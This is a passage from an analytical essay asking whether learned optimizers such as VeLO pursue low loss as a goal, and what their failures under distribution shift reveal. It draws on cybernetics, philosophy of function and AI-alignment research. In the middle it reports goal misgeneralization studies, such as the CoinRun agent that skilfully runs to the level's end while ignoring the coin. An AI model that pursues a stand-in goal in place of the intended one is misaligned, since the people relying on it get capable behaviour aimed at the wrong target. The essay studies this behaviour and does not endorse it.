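The 2016 optimizer that failed so widely was trained on a single small network, so the model predicts tuned responses. VeLO's training was far more varied, but the paper also suggests that a limit on running time favours working things out in advance, and VeLO's per-parameter network has to use very little compute. The model's assumption that each kind of task needs a wholly different policy is also unrealistic here. Moving against the gradient helps with nearly all of them, so there is less pressure on meta-training to produce anything more elaborate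 than a good set of tuned responses. These are reasons to think a shaped rule fairly likely before considering the evidence from the failures, but an optimizer could also pursue low loss without containing a search.

*Thoughts on Dangerous Learned Optimization*, a forum post whose author describes its status as "confused", suggests that whether a network is optimizing can vary with the input. Neural networks are brittle, so a learned optimization algorithm may stop optimizing when the inputs differ enough from those in training. The post also predicts that a true optimizer would keep optimizing on unfamiliar inputs, perhaps for the wrong thing, whereas other systems would break.

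The post is mainly about language models and other predictors, but the diverging runs look more like an optimizer breaking down than one competently pursuing something else. When VeLO's updates made a language model's weights enormous, nothing suggested that large weights were a target. This is evidence against the optimizer skilfully pursuing a goal other than low loss, but much weaker evidence against it pursuing low loss unskilfully. If an optimizer can stop pursuing low loss on unfamiliar inputs, a failure there doesn't show that it wasn't pursuing low loss on familiar ones. On this account, the failures show at most that the optimizer wasn't pursuing low loss during the failed runs.

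### Inside four learned optimizers

To study the internal workings of learned optimizers, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, meta-trained a separate optimizer for each of four tasks: fitting a linear regression, minimizing the Rosenbrock function (a two-variable test function with a curved valley), training a small network to separate two crescents of points, and training a convolutional network to recognize handwritten digits. On its own task, each learned optimizer achieved a lower average loss over the run than carefully tuned versions of Adam and two other hand-designed optimizers.

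Each was a recurrent network with a memory state h, and its only input was the gradient. It worked in two stages:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), g(t))

φ(t+1) = φ(t) + w·h(t+1)

The function F updates the memory, and the readout weights w turn the memory into a change in the parameter. Maheswaranathan and colleagues held the memory at some value, varied the gradient and plotted the resulting update. For gradient descent, this plot is a straight line whose steepness is the learning rate. For a learned optimizer, the steepness in the middle of the curve is an effective learning rate, which can change with the memory. The team used these curves to identify four mechanisms.

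The first was gradient clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how far one very large gradient can move a parameter. The curves flattened at large gradients, which has the same effect. The team then compared the curves with the gradients each optimizer received on its task. On linear regression, nearly all the gradients fell on the straight part of the curve, so the optimizer rarely clipped them. On the Rosenbrock function, a small but significant share reached the flat part.

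Momentum, which carries some of each update over into the next, took more work to find. The team looked for fixed points, which are memory states that stay put while the gradient is zero, and replaced F near them with a linear approximation. The memory then split into independent components, each of which followed

v(t+1) = βv(t) + αg(t) + constant

Apart from the constant, this is the textbook formula for momentum, where β sets how slowly the influence of old gradients decays. On the digit task, the momentum came from several components with different values of β.

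To find learning rate schedules, the team fed the optimizers gradients of zero and tracked their memory. The memory kept changing, and in two of the four optimizers (those for linear regression and digits) the effective learning rate rose and then fell. Engineers often write this kind of warm-up and decay into a training run by hand.

The last mechanism was learning rate adaptation. When the team held the gradient at a constant nonzero value, the memory settled at a different point for each value. Larger gradients led to points where the curve was flatter, so a run of large gradients reduced the effective learning rate. The digit optimizer adjusted its rate by a different mechanism and also used different rates for different layers of the network.

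The schedules are the best internal evidence for a shaped rule, because they depend on elapsed time and need no information about how training is going. The optimizer's constants can also come from its earlier training. The *Appendix for Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* describes an optimizer that had in effect relearned plain momentum on linear regression, with a learning rate and a β that matched the best values for that set of problems. It would start from the same two values on other problems, whether or not they suited. The appendix suggests that this kind of tuning may make an optimizer generalize less well, but it compares optimizers on their own tasks, so it doesn't measure this effect.

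Learning rate adaptation is harder for this view to explain, because it is a form of feedback. Divergence often brings large gradients, so an optimizer that takes smaller steps when gradients are large may slow the divergence. But such an optimizer is responding to the size of the gradient rather than the loss.

The toy network with a loss of φ² diverged when it started at φ = 3 with a learning rate of 1.1. Suppose an optimizer instead cuts the rate to 0.95 whenever the gradient's size reaches 8, and returns it to 1.1 when the size falls below 8. The loss no longer explodes, but it climbs from 9 and then moves between about 13 and 23 forever, because the optimizer keeps returning to the higher rate. The lower rate on its own would bring the loss down to nearly zero. An optimizer guided by the loss would therefore have reason to keep it, but this optimizer's rule only requires it to respond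 to the gradient's size.

These four optimizers were small, and each was trained on one kind of problem. Maheswaranathan and colleagues say they still don't fully understand how the mechanisms fit together. They present their methods as a way to study when learned optimizers generalize, but didn't use them to trace a failure on an unfamiliar task.

### Low regret and causal models

A mathematical result seems to offer a more general way to infer from a system's failures that it has no goal. Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes a decision in an uncertain environment and receives utility. Its regret is the gap between its expected utility and that of the best possible policy. They shift the environment in many ways, for example by forcing a variable to a fixed value, adding a constant to it, or choosing at random between such changes.

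They prove that if an agent keeps its regret low under all these shifts, its choices contain an approximate causal model of the environment. A causal model describes which variables influence which and how strongly, so it gives the effects of changing one of them. The model is exact at zero regret, and for small amounts of regret the bound on its error grows in proportion to the regret. The theorem holds for almost all tasks of the kind they study, except in environments whose parameters are finely balanced.

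A small example shows how an agent's choices can reveal its model. An agent bets on whether a hidden lamp is on, and the lamp is on 80% of the time. An experimenter announces that she will force it off with probability q. The chance that it is on becomes 0.8(1 − q), which drops below one half when q passes 0.375. A perfect agent switches its bet at that point, so someone who sees only the bets can work backwards from 0.375 to the 80%. The proof does this for every variable that affects the utility, using mixtures of shifts to find the points where the best decision changes.

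An agent's failure under a shift does not prove that it has no causal model, because the theorem applies only to agents that succeed. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse: an accurate causal model is enough to work out low-regret policies under such shifts. An optimizer that had an accurate model of inner training, knew what had changed, and could make full use of the model should therefore not fail badly. When one does fail badly, at least one of these conditions is missing.

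Even this is only suggestive for learned optimizers. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't alter the part of the environment on which its utility depends. Inner training breaks this assumption at every step, because each update changes the weights, which determine the next gradient. Richens and Everitt expect that they could drop the assumption, but *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which builds on their theorems, still lists it as a restriction. Richens and Everitt also note that changes to the set of variables don't fit naturally into their framework, and giving an optimizer a larger network or a new architecture is such a change. Their agents also receive a description of the shift that has occurred, which the 2016 optimizer doesn't get when someone replaces sigmoid units with ELU.

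*General agents contain world models* (2025) extends the idea to tasks with many steps, which are closer to inner training. But its result applies to agents that can reach a wide range of goals, and a learned optimizer has at most one.

But even if the failing optimizer lacks a model of inner training, it might still have a goal. A thermostat meets the definition of goal pursuit without a model of how heat moves through a house. According to *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), an agent with purely short-sighted goals doesn't need an accurate model of its environment, and even a constant policy can be enough for immediate control. An optimizer might likewise pursue a lower loss at the next step without modeling the whole run. Such an optimizer would do badly at securing a low loss 200,000 steps later, which does require a model, because it pursues only the next step's loss.

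An optimizer that lacks a model lacks information, which is one form of limited competence, so the theorem fits the rival view at least as well as this one. It supports the shaped-rule view on a narrower point. An optimizer with no model of inner training can't foresee that its next updates will raise the loss. If the loss guides such an optimizer at all, it does so only through feedback, after the loss has changed.

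### Mechanisms and control by the outcome

Everything that pursues a goal is made of shaped mechanisms, so finding them in a learned optimizer doesn't rule out that it pursues low loss. A driver looking for a hospital uses a brain that natural selection shaped. Tooby and Cosmides say that even planning depends on evolved ways of sorting situations into kinds. A chess program finds strong moves only by executing instructions. A learned optimizer could likewise pursue low loss through momentum, clipping and a learning-rate schedule.

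A defender of the shaped-rule view can accept all this and reply that the outcome does not control the optimizer's updates. If the chess position changes so that the usual move would lose the queen, the program plays another move, because its instructions evaluate where each move leads. The equivalent test for an optimizer is to change the loss while keeping the gradients the same. An optimizer that receives only the gradient must produce the same updates as before.

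That test is unfair as it stands. A driver who sees the same road as before won't turn either, however much the real road has changed. The gradient also comes from the loss, so an optimizer that follows it is responding to something about the outcome. The defender replies that the gradient gives the direction in which the loss falls, not whether the last step lowered it. In the toy run with a learning rate of 1.1, the loss rises at every step even though the gradient always has the right sign.

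An optimizer with a memory could still detect the overshooting in that run without reading the loss directly, because the gradients alternate in sign and grow by a fifth at each step. If the outcome controlled its updates, it would use such patterns to change them. The rebuilt 2016 optimizer had a memory and didn't recover in 10,000 steps, so there is a good case for the shaped-rule view of that optimizer. The view has to make a riskier prediction about VeLO: changing only the loss inputs should do little to make its updates better suited to a failing run.

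## The view that a goal-pursuer of limited competence would fail the same way

AlphaGo, the Go program that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, would lose consistently to its successor AlphaZero. Adam Shimi (2020), in *Focus*, argues that these losses would not make AlphaGo any less directed at winning. A poor player is still trying to win, despite usually losing. Describing a system as having a goal helps predict its moves but doesn't imply that the system will succeed.

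The example counts against the first premise of the shaped-rule argument, that a system pursuing an outcome changes its means when they stop working. AlphaGo would keep choosing moves the way it had learned, even if it kept losing, because it has no other way to choose them. A defender of learned optimizers can likewise say that the optimizer in a diverging run keeps making the kind of updates it learned to make because it has no better ones.

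Even in games it loses, AlphaGo compares moves by where they lead and answers its opponent's threats. The evidence that it is trying to win comes mostly from those moves, not from the final score. The equivalent evidence for a diverging optimizer, if there is any, would have to come from its individual updates.

### Focus

Shimi proposes to measure how hard a system is trying, which he calls focus, separately from how well it does. He treats the system as a policy, a function from situations to actions, and the goal as a set of states. The calculation has four steps:

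1. Define a reward of 1 in the goal states and 0 everywhere else.
2. Collect all the policies that reinforcement learning could produce from this reward, including the clumsy ones from early in training.
3. Measure the distance from the system's policy to the nearest policy in the collection, for example by counting the situations in which the two act differently.
4. Score the system's focus as higher the smaller that distance is.

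A half-trained Go program that loses every game is in the collection, so it has as much focus on winning as a champion.

The main difficulty, as Shimi points out, is that without a minimum amount of training, every policy is in the collection for every goal, because training could start from that policy and stop immediately. He suggests requiring enough training to update the estimated value of every state at least once. A commenter replies that a Go program that had visited every state would be extremely strong, so the requirement would exclude the weak players that the measure was meant to include. If the program instead approximates the values with a function that covers many states at once, the requirement may be too weak. Shimi wrote in the comments that he was no longer convinced by this requirement and had no decent replacement.

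Limiting the amount of training would not be enough anyway. Another comment describes a contrived learning algorithm that outputs one particular policy whenever the goal is G and learns normally for any other goal. If such algorithms are allowed, any policy can count as focused on G.

Shimi's measure counts VeLO as pursuing low loss too easily. Evolution strategies can serve as a reinforcement learning method, as they did in the Ant test, and they produced VeLO by rewarding low final loss. VeLO is therefore in the collection for low loss and has maximal focus, at least on its practice tasks. On the shaped-rule view, VeLO was trained this way, but that doesn't make the finished rule a goal-pursuer. The measure can't settle this disagreement, because Shimi takes any policy that results from training on a reward to be aiming at the goal "by definition".

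A suggestion from the comments makes the measure more useful for failures under distribution shift. It defines the goal across many environments, compares the system with policies trained in each one, and uses the worst match as the score. The 2016 optimizer's θ was trained on a small sigmoid network and may be far from any θ that training on convolutional networks would produce. If so, the optimizer's focus on low loss across both kinds of network would be small, however well it did on the sigmoid network. But this result also depends on a minimum amount of training that nobody has managed to specify.

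### Over-correction

Some purposeful acts fail because of the corrections meant to make them succeed. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) describes a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. At rest he has no obvious problem. When he carries a glass of water from a table to his mouth, his hand swings from side to side, more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills.

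They compare him to a machine that steers towards a moving light. If the machine turns too far, a stronger signal turns it back too far the other way, and it misses the light after a series of growing swings. The toy run with a learning rate of 1.1 has the same pattern, because each overshoot produces a larger gradient in the opposite direction.

This kind of failure was once evidence for control by feedback. Wiener (1948) recalls in *Cybernetics* that he and Bigelow, while working on how to aim anti-aircraft guns, concluded that the solution had to rely on feedback, both in the apparatus and in the people operating it. They asked Rosenblueth about oscillations in the nervous system, and his account of "purpose tremor" confirmed their hypothesis. A movement that receives no correction can miss its target, but it doesn't swing back and forth around it. Rosenblueth and colleagues' example of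 an uncorrected movement is a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for the snake to adjust its aim.

Growing oscillations in a training run are similarly good evidence that the gradient steers the updates. Both views of learned optimizers include this claim, so the oscillations barely favour one over the other. They differ on whether steering by the gradient amounts to pursuing low loss. It probably does by the standard of Rosenblueth and colleagues, who count behaviour as purposeful and guided by feedback if the remaining distance from the goal controls it. On the toy loss φ², the gradient is 2φ, which is proportional to the distance from the minimum. By this standard, even plain gradient descent pursues low loss, including when its learning rate is too high.

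The standard is hard to apply to the diverging run. Rosenblueth and colleagues require negative feedback, which reduces the error, and they attribute the growing swings to feedback that has become positive. One could conclude that the machine then stops pursuing the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues evidently don't conclude this about the patient, whose purpose they describe as unfulfilled, but other evidence, such as his agreeing to pick up the glass, makes his purpose clear. A diverging optimizer provides no such evidence, and its failure need not involve oscillation. When VeLO's weights grew enormous on the 100-million-parameter language model, Metz and colleagues reported the growth but no widening swings.

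Rosenblueth and colleagues also distinguish two limits on purposeful behaviour, which correspond to lacking information and lacking skill. A bloodhound follows a trail without predicting where it leads, because smell gives it information only about position. A machine that predicts the path of a light needs both a light sensor and a structure that can interpret the sensor's signal. The 2016 optimizer has no sensor for the loss, but VeLO does. If VeLO pursues low loss and still fails, it may therefore have trouble interpreting the signal.

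The philosopher Israel Scheffler argued in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959) that an account of purpose must cover goals that are never reached, including those that cannot be. This is a problem for Rosenblueth and colleagues, who define a goal as a final condition involving some other object or event and require signals from that object or event to guide the behavior. A man can search a drawer for keys he left at the office, and no signal from the keys guides his search. Similarly, an optimizer can train a network that is too small for its data, so that no setting of the weights has a low loss. A high final loss then can't show that the optimizer wasn't pursuing a low one.

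### Losing the ability or pursuing the wrong goal

Also, a failing optimizer might have a goal other than low loss. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways a trained system can fail in unfamiliar conditions. In a capability failure, it no longer does anything useful. In goal misgeneralization, it still acts capably but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

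Their main example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. In a capability failure, the character instead dies or gets stuck. Langosco and colleagues illustrate this in their conference slides by changing the contrast of the image the agent receives.

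A further experiment tested whether the agent had learned to move right or to head for the wall at the end of the level. The team made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests that it had learned to move right. Another part of the same system, which estimated future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so even one trained system can contain two different stand-ins for the same goal.

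By the standard of Langosco and colleagues, the late rise in the rebuilt 2016 optimizer's loss and the damage from swapping sigmoid units for ELU both look like capability failures. Goal misgeneralization is another possible explanation for the rise. The optimizer's practice runs lasted 100 steps, so it could have been pursuing a low loss over the first 100 steps, with no reason to avoid a rise after that. But nothing in the later part of the run looks like capable pursuit of that goal or any other, and the hypothesis doesn't explain why the ELU swap did so much damage.

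A wrong goal better fits some runs in which the optimizer merely fell behind a rival. A system that pursued quick early progress would behave as RNNprop did on its long run, where hand-designed optimizers eventually overtook it. Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments shows how a system can learn such a goal. Their agent was rewarded for opening chests with keys, in mazes where keys were scarce. When they made keys plentiful, it still collected all of them before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. An optimizer might similarly learn to lower the loss as much as possible at each step, which usually, but not always, helps make the final loss low. The results for RNNprop can't distinguish that goal from pursuing a low final loss with limited skill.

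### How a test for agents classifies failures

To make their distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues use a method from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, for calculating how probable it is that a system is an agent. A device is a system described by how it responds to its inputs, and an agent is one described by the goal it pursues. The method starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule:

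P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)]

The probability that an agent would produce the actions is an average over the goals it might have, while for a device the average is over the tables of responses it might contain.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a marker moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. A device here responds only to its last move and the type of square ahead. When the marker ran in circles for 25 steps, the method classified it as a device with near certainty. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, the method classified it as an agent, at odds of nearly 100,000 to 1. The balloon was hard enough to reach that a goal explained even a poor route there better than a device did.

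The method therefore allows for some incompetence. When the marker instead moved at random for 100 steps, the method gave a 92% probability that a device had produced the moves. But neither the device description nor the agent description fitted these moves well. Giving each of the four directions a probability of one quarter at every step would have predicted them better than either. The 92% means only that the agent description fitted slightly worse than the device description.

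Langosco and colleagues say that a policy has undergone goal misgeneralization if its reward is low in the new environment and the agent description is, on average, more probable than the device description. They tested this definition on paths through a larger grid, simulated with rules they wrote rather than with trained policies. To imitate a capability failure, they had the marker move at random for 50 steps unless it came upon a memorized route to the goal, which it then followed. The probability of the agent description was only 0.067 for this behavior, compared with 0.9999 for a path that led efficiently to the wrong place.

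So the criterion classifies a policy that does nothing sensible as not being an agent, and it might well do the same for a diverging optimizer. That would be weaker evidence against the optimizer pursuing low loss than it seems, because the calculation allows for only one kind of incompetence, in which an agent knows the best action at every step but sometimes takes a random one instead. A learner driver who brakes too late at every junction makes a different kind of error, as does an optimizer whose every update is too large. Failing the test would be evidence that the optimizer doesn't pursue low loss expertly with occasional slips, but little evidence that it doesn't pursue low loss while making the same mistake every time.

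Orseau and colleagues also say that the result depends on how simple each description is. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, which can play well without looking ahead, is easier to describe as wanting to win, because the alternative is a long list of weights. VeLO resembles AlphaGo in this respect. The optimizer that had relearned plain momentum has a one-line formula, so it is more like the thermostat or something simpler. But a short description is useful only if it predicts the updates, and "it lowers the loss" predicts them wrongly when a run diverges.

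### Inferring a goal from a failed plan

In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) provide a better model of incompetence for agents that plan. They note that even 18-month-old children can tell what an adult is trying to do from a failed attempt, and will help. In their model, an agent searches for a plan until it has used up a limited budget, carries out the most promising partial plan, and then searches again. A small budget leads to short-sighted mistakes.

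An observer who knows the environment can use this model to infer an agent's goal from its moves. The team's algorithm keeps several hypotheses, each combining a goal with a partial plan. After every move, it gives more weight to the hypotheses under which that move was likely, and it extends a hypothesis's plan only when the agent has gone beyond it. The algorithm can therefore revise its guess about the goal while the agent is still acting.

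One test used a maze with three gems, locked doors, and keys that each worked only once. In one example, the agent wanted the blue gem, but reaching it required two more keys from elsewhere in the maze. The agent used its only key on the first door in its way and got stuck. The algorithm still identified the blue gem as the goal, because the agent had walked past the door to the red gem, and a short-sighted planner would have opened the other door only if it wanted the blue gem.

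Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the algorithm's guesses with those of eight people who watched ten such paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a standard method that assumes agents know the best action but choose with some randomness. This was a pilot study with a small sample. The algorithm also did well on paths produced by human players, ranking the right gem first 79% of the time when three quarters of the path was complete.

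These results support the idea that a failure can reveal a goal if someone pursuing that goal would fail in that particular way, but they don't transfer easily to learned optimizers. The algorithm assumes that the agent has one of a short list of goals and infers which one, whereas the dispute about learned optimizers is whether they have a goal at all. VeLO also has no visible search, so it has no search budget that could run out and no unfinished plan to recognize. In a comment on Shimi's post, one of the paper's authors points out that the model separates skill at searching from the effort put into it. An update rule that doesn't search has neither for the model to adjust.

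Incompetence could instead be modeled as a wrong guess about how sharply the loss curves. Suppose an agent knows the current loss and gradient, guesses the curvature, and wants the lowest possible loss after its next step. If it guesses a curvature of 1/α, its best choice is exactly the gradient descent step φ − αg. Such an agent would therefore produce the diverging toy run if it guessed about 0.91 when the true curvature was 2. It would expect its first step to lower the loss, but the loss would rise. If it never revised its guess, it would keep making the same mistake.

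Here a goal-pursuer with limited competence fails in exactly the same way as a shaped rule, since every update is identical. This is also a reason to be suspicious of the method, because the mistaken guess was chosen to fit the updates, and a different guess could have made the same updates fit a different goal.

### Pursuing high loss badly

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's skills and biases. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π.

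For any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. One such planner outputs π whatever the reward is. More observation doesn't help identify the reward function, because the result holds even for an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann write about human preferences, but this proof doesn't depend on the policy being human.

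The diverging toy run replaces φ with φ − 1.1 × 2φ at every step. At least four explanations fit it equally well:

| What the optimizer wants | How it chooses its updates |
|---|---|
| Low loss | Moves in the direction that lowers the loss, but much too far |
| High loss | Moves in the opposite direction to the one that raises the loss, but much too far |
| Nothing | Applies a fixed formula |
| To make these exact updates | Chooses whichever update it wants most |

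The high-loss explanation reverses both parts of the low-loss one. If p moves up the slope of whatever reward it is given, −p moves down that slope. The two reversals cancel out, so −p with the negated reward produces the same updates as p with the original reward.

The final results don't distinguish between these two explanations either. The 2016 optimizer's success on the sigmoid network could mean that it pursued low loss well or high loss badly, and its failure with ELU units could mean that it pursued low loss badly or high loss well. Someone who saw only the failed runs and judged by results would conclude that it pursued high loss.

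Choosing the simplest explanation does not show that a learned optimizer pursues low loss. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few instructions, so in any reasonable programming language the low-loss and high-loss explanations are about equally simple. The explanation with no goal is at least as simple. Its pair consists of little more than the policy, and no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy, because any such pair can be used to compute it.

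That pair is the shaped-rule view in formal terms, a fixed mapping with no outcome guiding it. For gradient descent and VeLO, simplicity gives no strong reason to prefer either this view or the goal-pursuing one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity favours such pairs for humans, because any sensible account of what people want and where they go wrong is very complicated. Their argument is much weaker for gradient descent, where "wants low loss, moves too far" is hardly longer than the formula. With VeLO, both explanations have to account for a large network of weights, and it isn't clear which would be shorter.

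### Independent evidence of competence

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring goals is hopeless. People routinely judge each other's goals and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions can't come from observation alone. The question for learned optimizers is which assumptions are reasonable.

Limited competence is, by definition, a lack of something, such as information, range or skill. This rules out the explanation that VeLO wants high loss but is too incompetent to get it, because VeLO did better than a heavily tuned NAdamW on most small tasks like those in its meta-training. A system that wanted high loss and lacked skill might make useless updates, but those wouldn't train networks. To beat a tuned optimizer by mistake, it would need to know which way the loss falls and then reliably do the opposite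 of what it wanted, which no lack of information, range or skill would produce.

We can't use the same assumption to decide whether an optimizer pursues a goal with limited competence or has no goal. To decide that, we have to establish what the optimizer can perceive and do before we use its limits to excuse a failure. Otherwise a defender can always propose exactly as much incompetence as the failure requires, and "limited competence" explains every result. Shimi's measure had the same weakness when it allowed policies with no training.

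By design, the 2016 optimizer doesn't receive the loss, so its failure to respond to the loss is no evidence that it lacks the goal of lowering it. It does receive gradients, and RNNprop, which also works from gradients, stayed stable on the same long run. The available information was therefore enough for some rule to train stably. If the rebuilt 2016 optimizer pursued low loss, it lacked a suitable range of updates or the skill to choose among them.

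Fewer limitations could explain VeLO's failure. It receives a signal that the loss is rising, so a lack of information about the loss can't explain why it didn't respond. The updates needed to train the 100-million-parameter language model were also within its range, because the same θ trained that model stably once Metz and colleagues added weight decay. The remaining explanation is a lack of skill, such as an inability to connect the rising loss with the growing weights. This is plausible because VeLO was trained mostly on much smaller tasks, but it needs evidence other than the diverging runs.

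Even with such support, the answer might depend on choices that the evidence doesn't settle. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to a reference frame. A list of what VeLO can perceive and do could be part of such a frame, and people with different lists could reach different verdicts on the same run. They can at least draw up their lists before running any experiments. If a defender says that VeLO couldn't use the rising-loss signal, and experiments then show it using that signal to rescue other runs of the same kind, the excuse fails and the diverging run counts against the claim that VeLO pursues low loss.

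## The view that the failures count neither way

The shaped-rule view and the limited-competence view can each explain most of the failures, which is some reason to put the likelihood ratio near 1. Further reasons come from the philosophy of biology, how researchers score a training run, and the peculiarities of reinforcement learning. These reasons are independent and apply to different failures.

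### Function and history

A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, so an account of function has to allow for things that fail to perform their functions. Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and Karen Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), argue that a trait's function is roughly the effect for which selection favoured it in the organism's ancestors. How well the trait performs now therefore makes no difference to what its function is. Millikan points out that sperm have the function of fertilizing eggs even though nearly all of them fail.

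The usual example is a frog, which flicks its tongue at small dark things that move past it. In a pond these are mostly insects, but in a laboratory the frog will also swallow a lead pellet. The tongue-flick still has the function of catching food, because it caught food for the frog's ancestors. Their success depended on small dark moving things usually being edible, and in the laboratory they usually aren't.

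An optimizer that runs past its horizon is in a similar position. The rebuilt 2016 optimizer has its weights because they gave low losses on a small sigmoid network over 100 steps. By step 400 it is far outside those conditions, but nothing that happens there can change why it has those weights, so it still has the function of lowering the loss even if the loss rises steeply.

The comparison with selection is loose. VeLO's meta-training compares altered copies of θ, but it pools their results instead of making new copies from the best ones. Andrychowicz and colleagues used gradient descent, which involves no competing copies. In both cases, though, θ has its values because of their effect on the loss, which seems to be what matters.

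A more serious objection is that having a function is weaker than pursuing a goal. A can opener has a function but doesn't pursue a goal. The farming family's custom of sowing on the first of May has the function of avoiding frost, but the family sows on that date even when frost is coming. Every shaped rule in a learned optimizer has a function in this sense, since by definition it exists because it lowered loss in the past. Someone who thinks VeLO is a shaped rule can therefore accept the whole argument and still deny that VeLO pursues low loss.

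Selection history also leaves it unclear what the function is. In *Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning* (1995), Neander argues that a frog snapping at a pellet is working properly, because its visual system is for detecting small, dark, moving things and the pellet is one. Millikan counts the snap as a mistake, because the frog's body needs the detector to find food. Selection favoured both detecting such things and finding food, because frogs got food by snapping at them.

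The same goes for the 2016 optimizer. Meta-training favoured both its way of turning gradients into steps and the low loss that those steps produced, so either could be its function. With ELU units, the optimizer still turned gradients into steps in that way, but it failed badly at producing low loss. The argument from function shows that a failure doesn't change what the optimizer was selected for, but it gives no reason to think that the optimizer pursued it.

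### Low loss at which step?

Some runs may look like failures only because someone checked the loss at the wrong time. VeLO's meta-objective counts only the loss at the last planned step, so the loss can level off or rise before then. Metz and colleagues found that targeting the average loss instead gave higher final losses. When they varied the planned length between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, the loss dropped rapidly near the end of each run. Someone who stopped a 10,000-step run at step 8,000 would underrate VeLO.

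The meta-objective also ignores everything after the last step. To see what happens there, Metz and colleagues took 620 tasks and divided 20,000 steps of training between two VeLO runs, with the break at a random point that was on average halfway. They tried four ways of continuing after the break:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Carry on past the planned number of steps | Worst final loss in 52% of tasks |
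| Restart VeLO from scratch on the partly trained network | Second worst, often with a sharp early rise in loss and a partial recovery |
| Keep VeLO's memory, but set the step count to zero and enter the length of the second run | Best of the four in 25% of tasks |
| Keep VeLO's memory and raise the planned number to the new total | Best of the four in 49% of tasks |

With the first method, the loss tended to creep upwards in the example examined. VeLO's meta-training had never included a step count above the planned total, and its inputs indicated that the run was already over. Correcting the planned total removed much of the damage. A single uninterrupted run still beat the corrected version, but only in 54% of tasks. Much of the trouble in this experiment therefore came from a false input, which could make an optimizer go wrong whether or not it pursues low loss.

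A target can also be too close. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, show that tuning an optimizer for its results after a few steps makes it reduce its step size too early. They call this short-horizon bias, and they study it with a noisy quadratic loss:

½ Σ hᵢ(φᵢ − cᵢ)²

Here hᵢ is the steepness of the loss in direction i. The minimum's location, cᵢ, varies around a fixed centre from one batch of data to the next, which imitates the noise in real training.

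An example with two weights shows the effect. The steepness is 1 for the first weight and 0.01 for the second, and only the first is noisy, with its minimum varying between batches with a standard deviation of 1. The second weight starts at 10, and noise has already scattered the first, so each contributes 0.5 to the expected loss above its minimum. With a learning rate of 1, the first weight jumps to the latest batch's minimum at each step and never settles, while the second shrinks by 1% per step. With a rate of 0.1, the first weight averages out most of the noise, but the second shrinks by only 0.1% per step.

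| Learning rate | Expected loss after 10 steps | Expected loss after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| 1 for 180 steps, then 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.05 |

Meta-training with a horizon of 10 steps would select the lower rate, which leaves nearly eight times as much loss at step 200 as the higher rate. The lower rate reduces loss quickly at first by reducing the noise, but it makes very little progress in the flat direction.

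Wu and colleagues ran a version with 1,000 directions. A schedule of learning rates and momentum tuned for the loss at step 250 reached a loss of 4.25. A greedy schedule, which always chose the best values for the next step, ended at 63.86, worse than the 42.19 reached with the best fixed values. The effect requires both noise and uneven steepness. When the team removed the noise, the greedy schedule did as well as the one tuned for step 250. They also proved a similar result for plain gradient descent when the steepness and the noise are the same in every direction.

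They found the same bias in a small network that recognizes digits. After 20,000 steps, the network's training loss was more than a thousand times higher with a learning rate schedule tuned for the first 100 steps than with one tuned for all 20,000.

These experiments tuned only learning rates and momentum, but Wu and colleagues argue that a learned update rule could contain such a schedule implicitly. That might explain why RNNprop, which was trained on 100-step runs, slowed down on a 10,000-step run until hand-designed optimizers overtook it. If its target was a low loss at about step 100, slowing down later was not a failure. A shaped rule selected for that target would also slow down, so the slowdown isn't evidence for either view.

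Divergence is much harder to discount this way. Short-horizon bias makes steps too small, but the rebuilt 2016 optimizer drove the loss steeply upwards. An optimizer aiming for low loss by step 100 would have no reason to raise the loss later, and it could have met that target just as well by leaving the weights alone after step 100.

Wu and colleagues did find one narrow target that led to instability. When they chose learning rates by looking five steps ahead on a single repeated batch, the rates became very large because the lookahead contained no noise. The 2016 optimizer was trained on changing batches, so this doesn't explain its divergence.

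A narrower target does not explain VeLO's worst runs either. Many of its runs on the 100-million-parameter language model diverged before their planned end, and its longest runs on the crystal-energy network ended with a worse model. These runs failed at the last step, the only step that meta-training scored.

### Is there a fixed loss in reinforcement learning?

In ordinary training, the data stay the same while the network changes, so a lower loss means a better fit to the same examples. In PPO, one of the two methods that Metz and colleagues used to train the simulated ant, the network's own behaviour produces the data. The policy (the network that chooses actions) collects a batch of experience by acting. The optimizer then updates the policy several times on that batch, and the updated policy collects the next batch.

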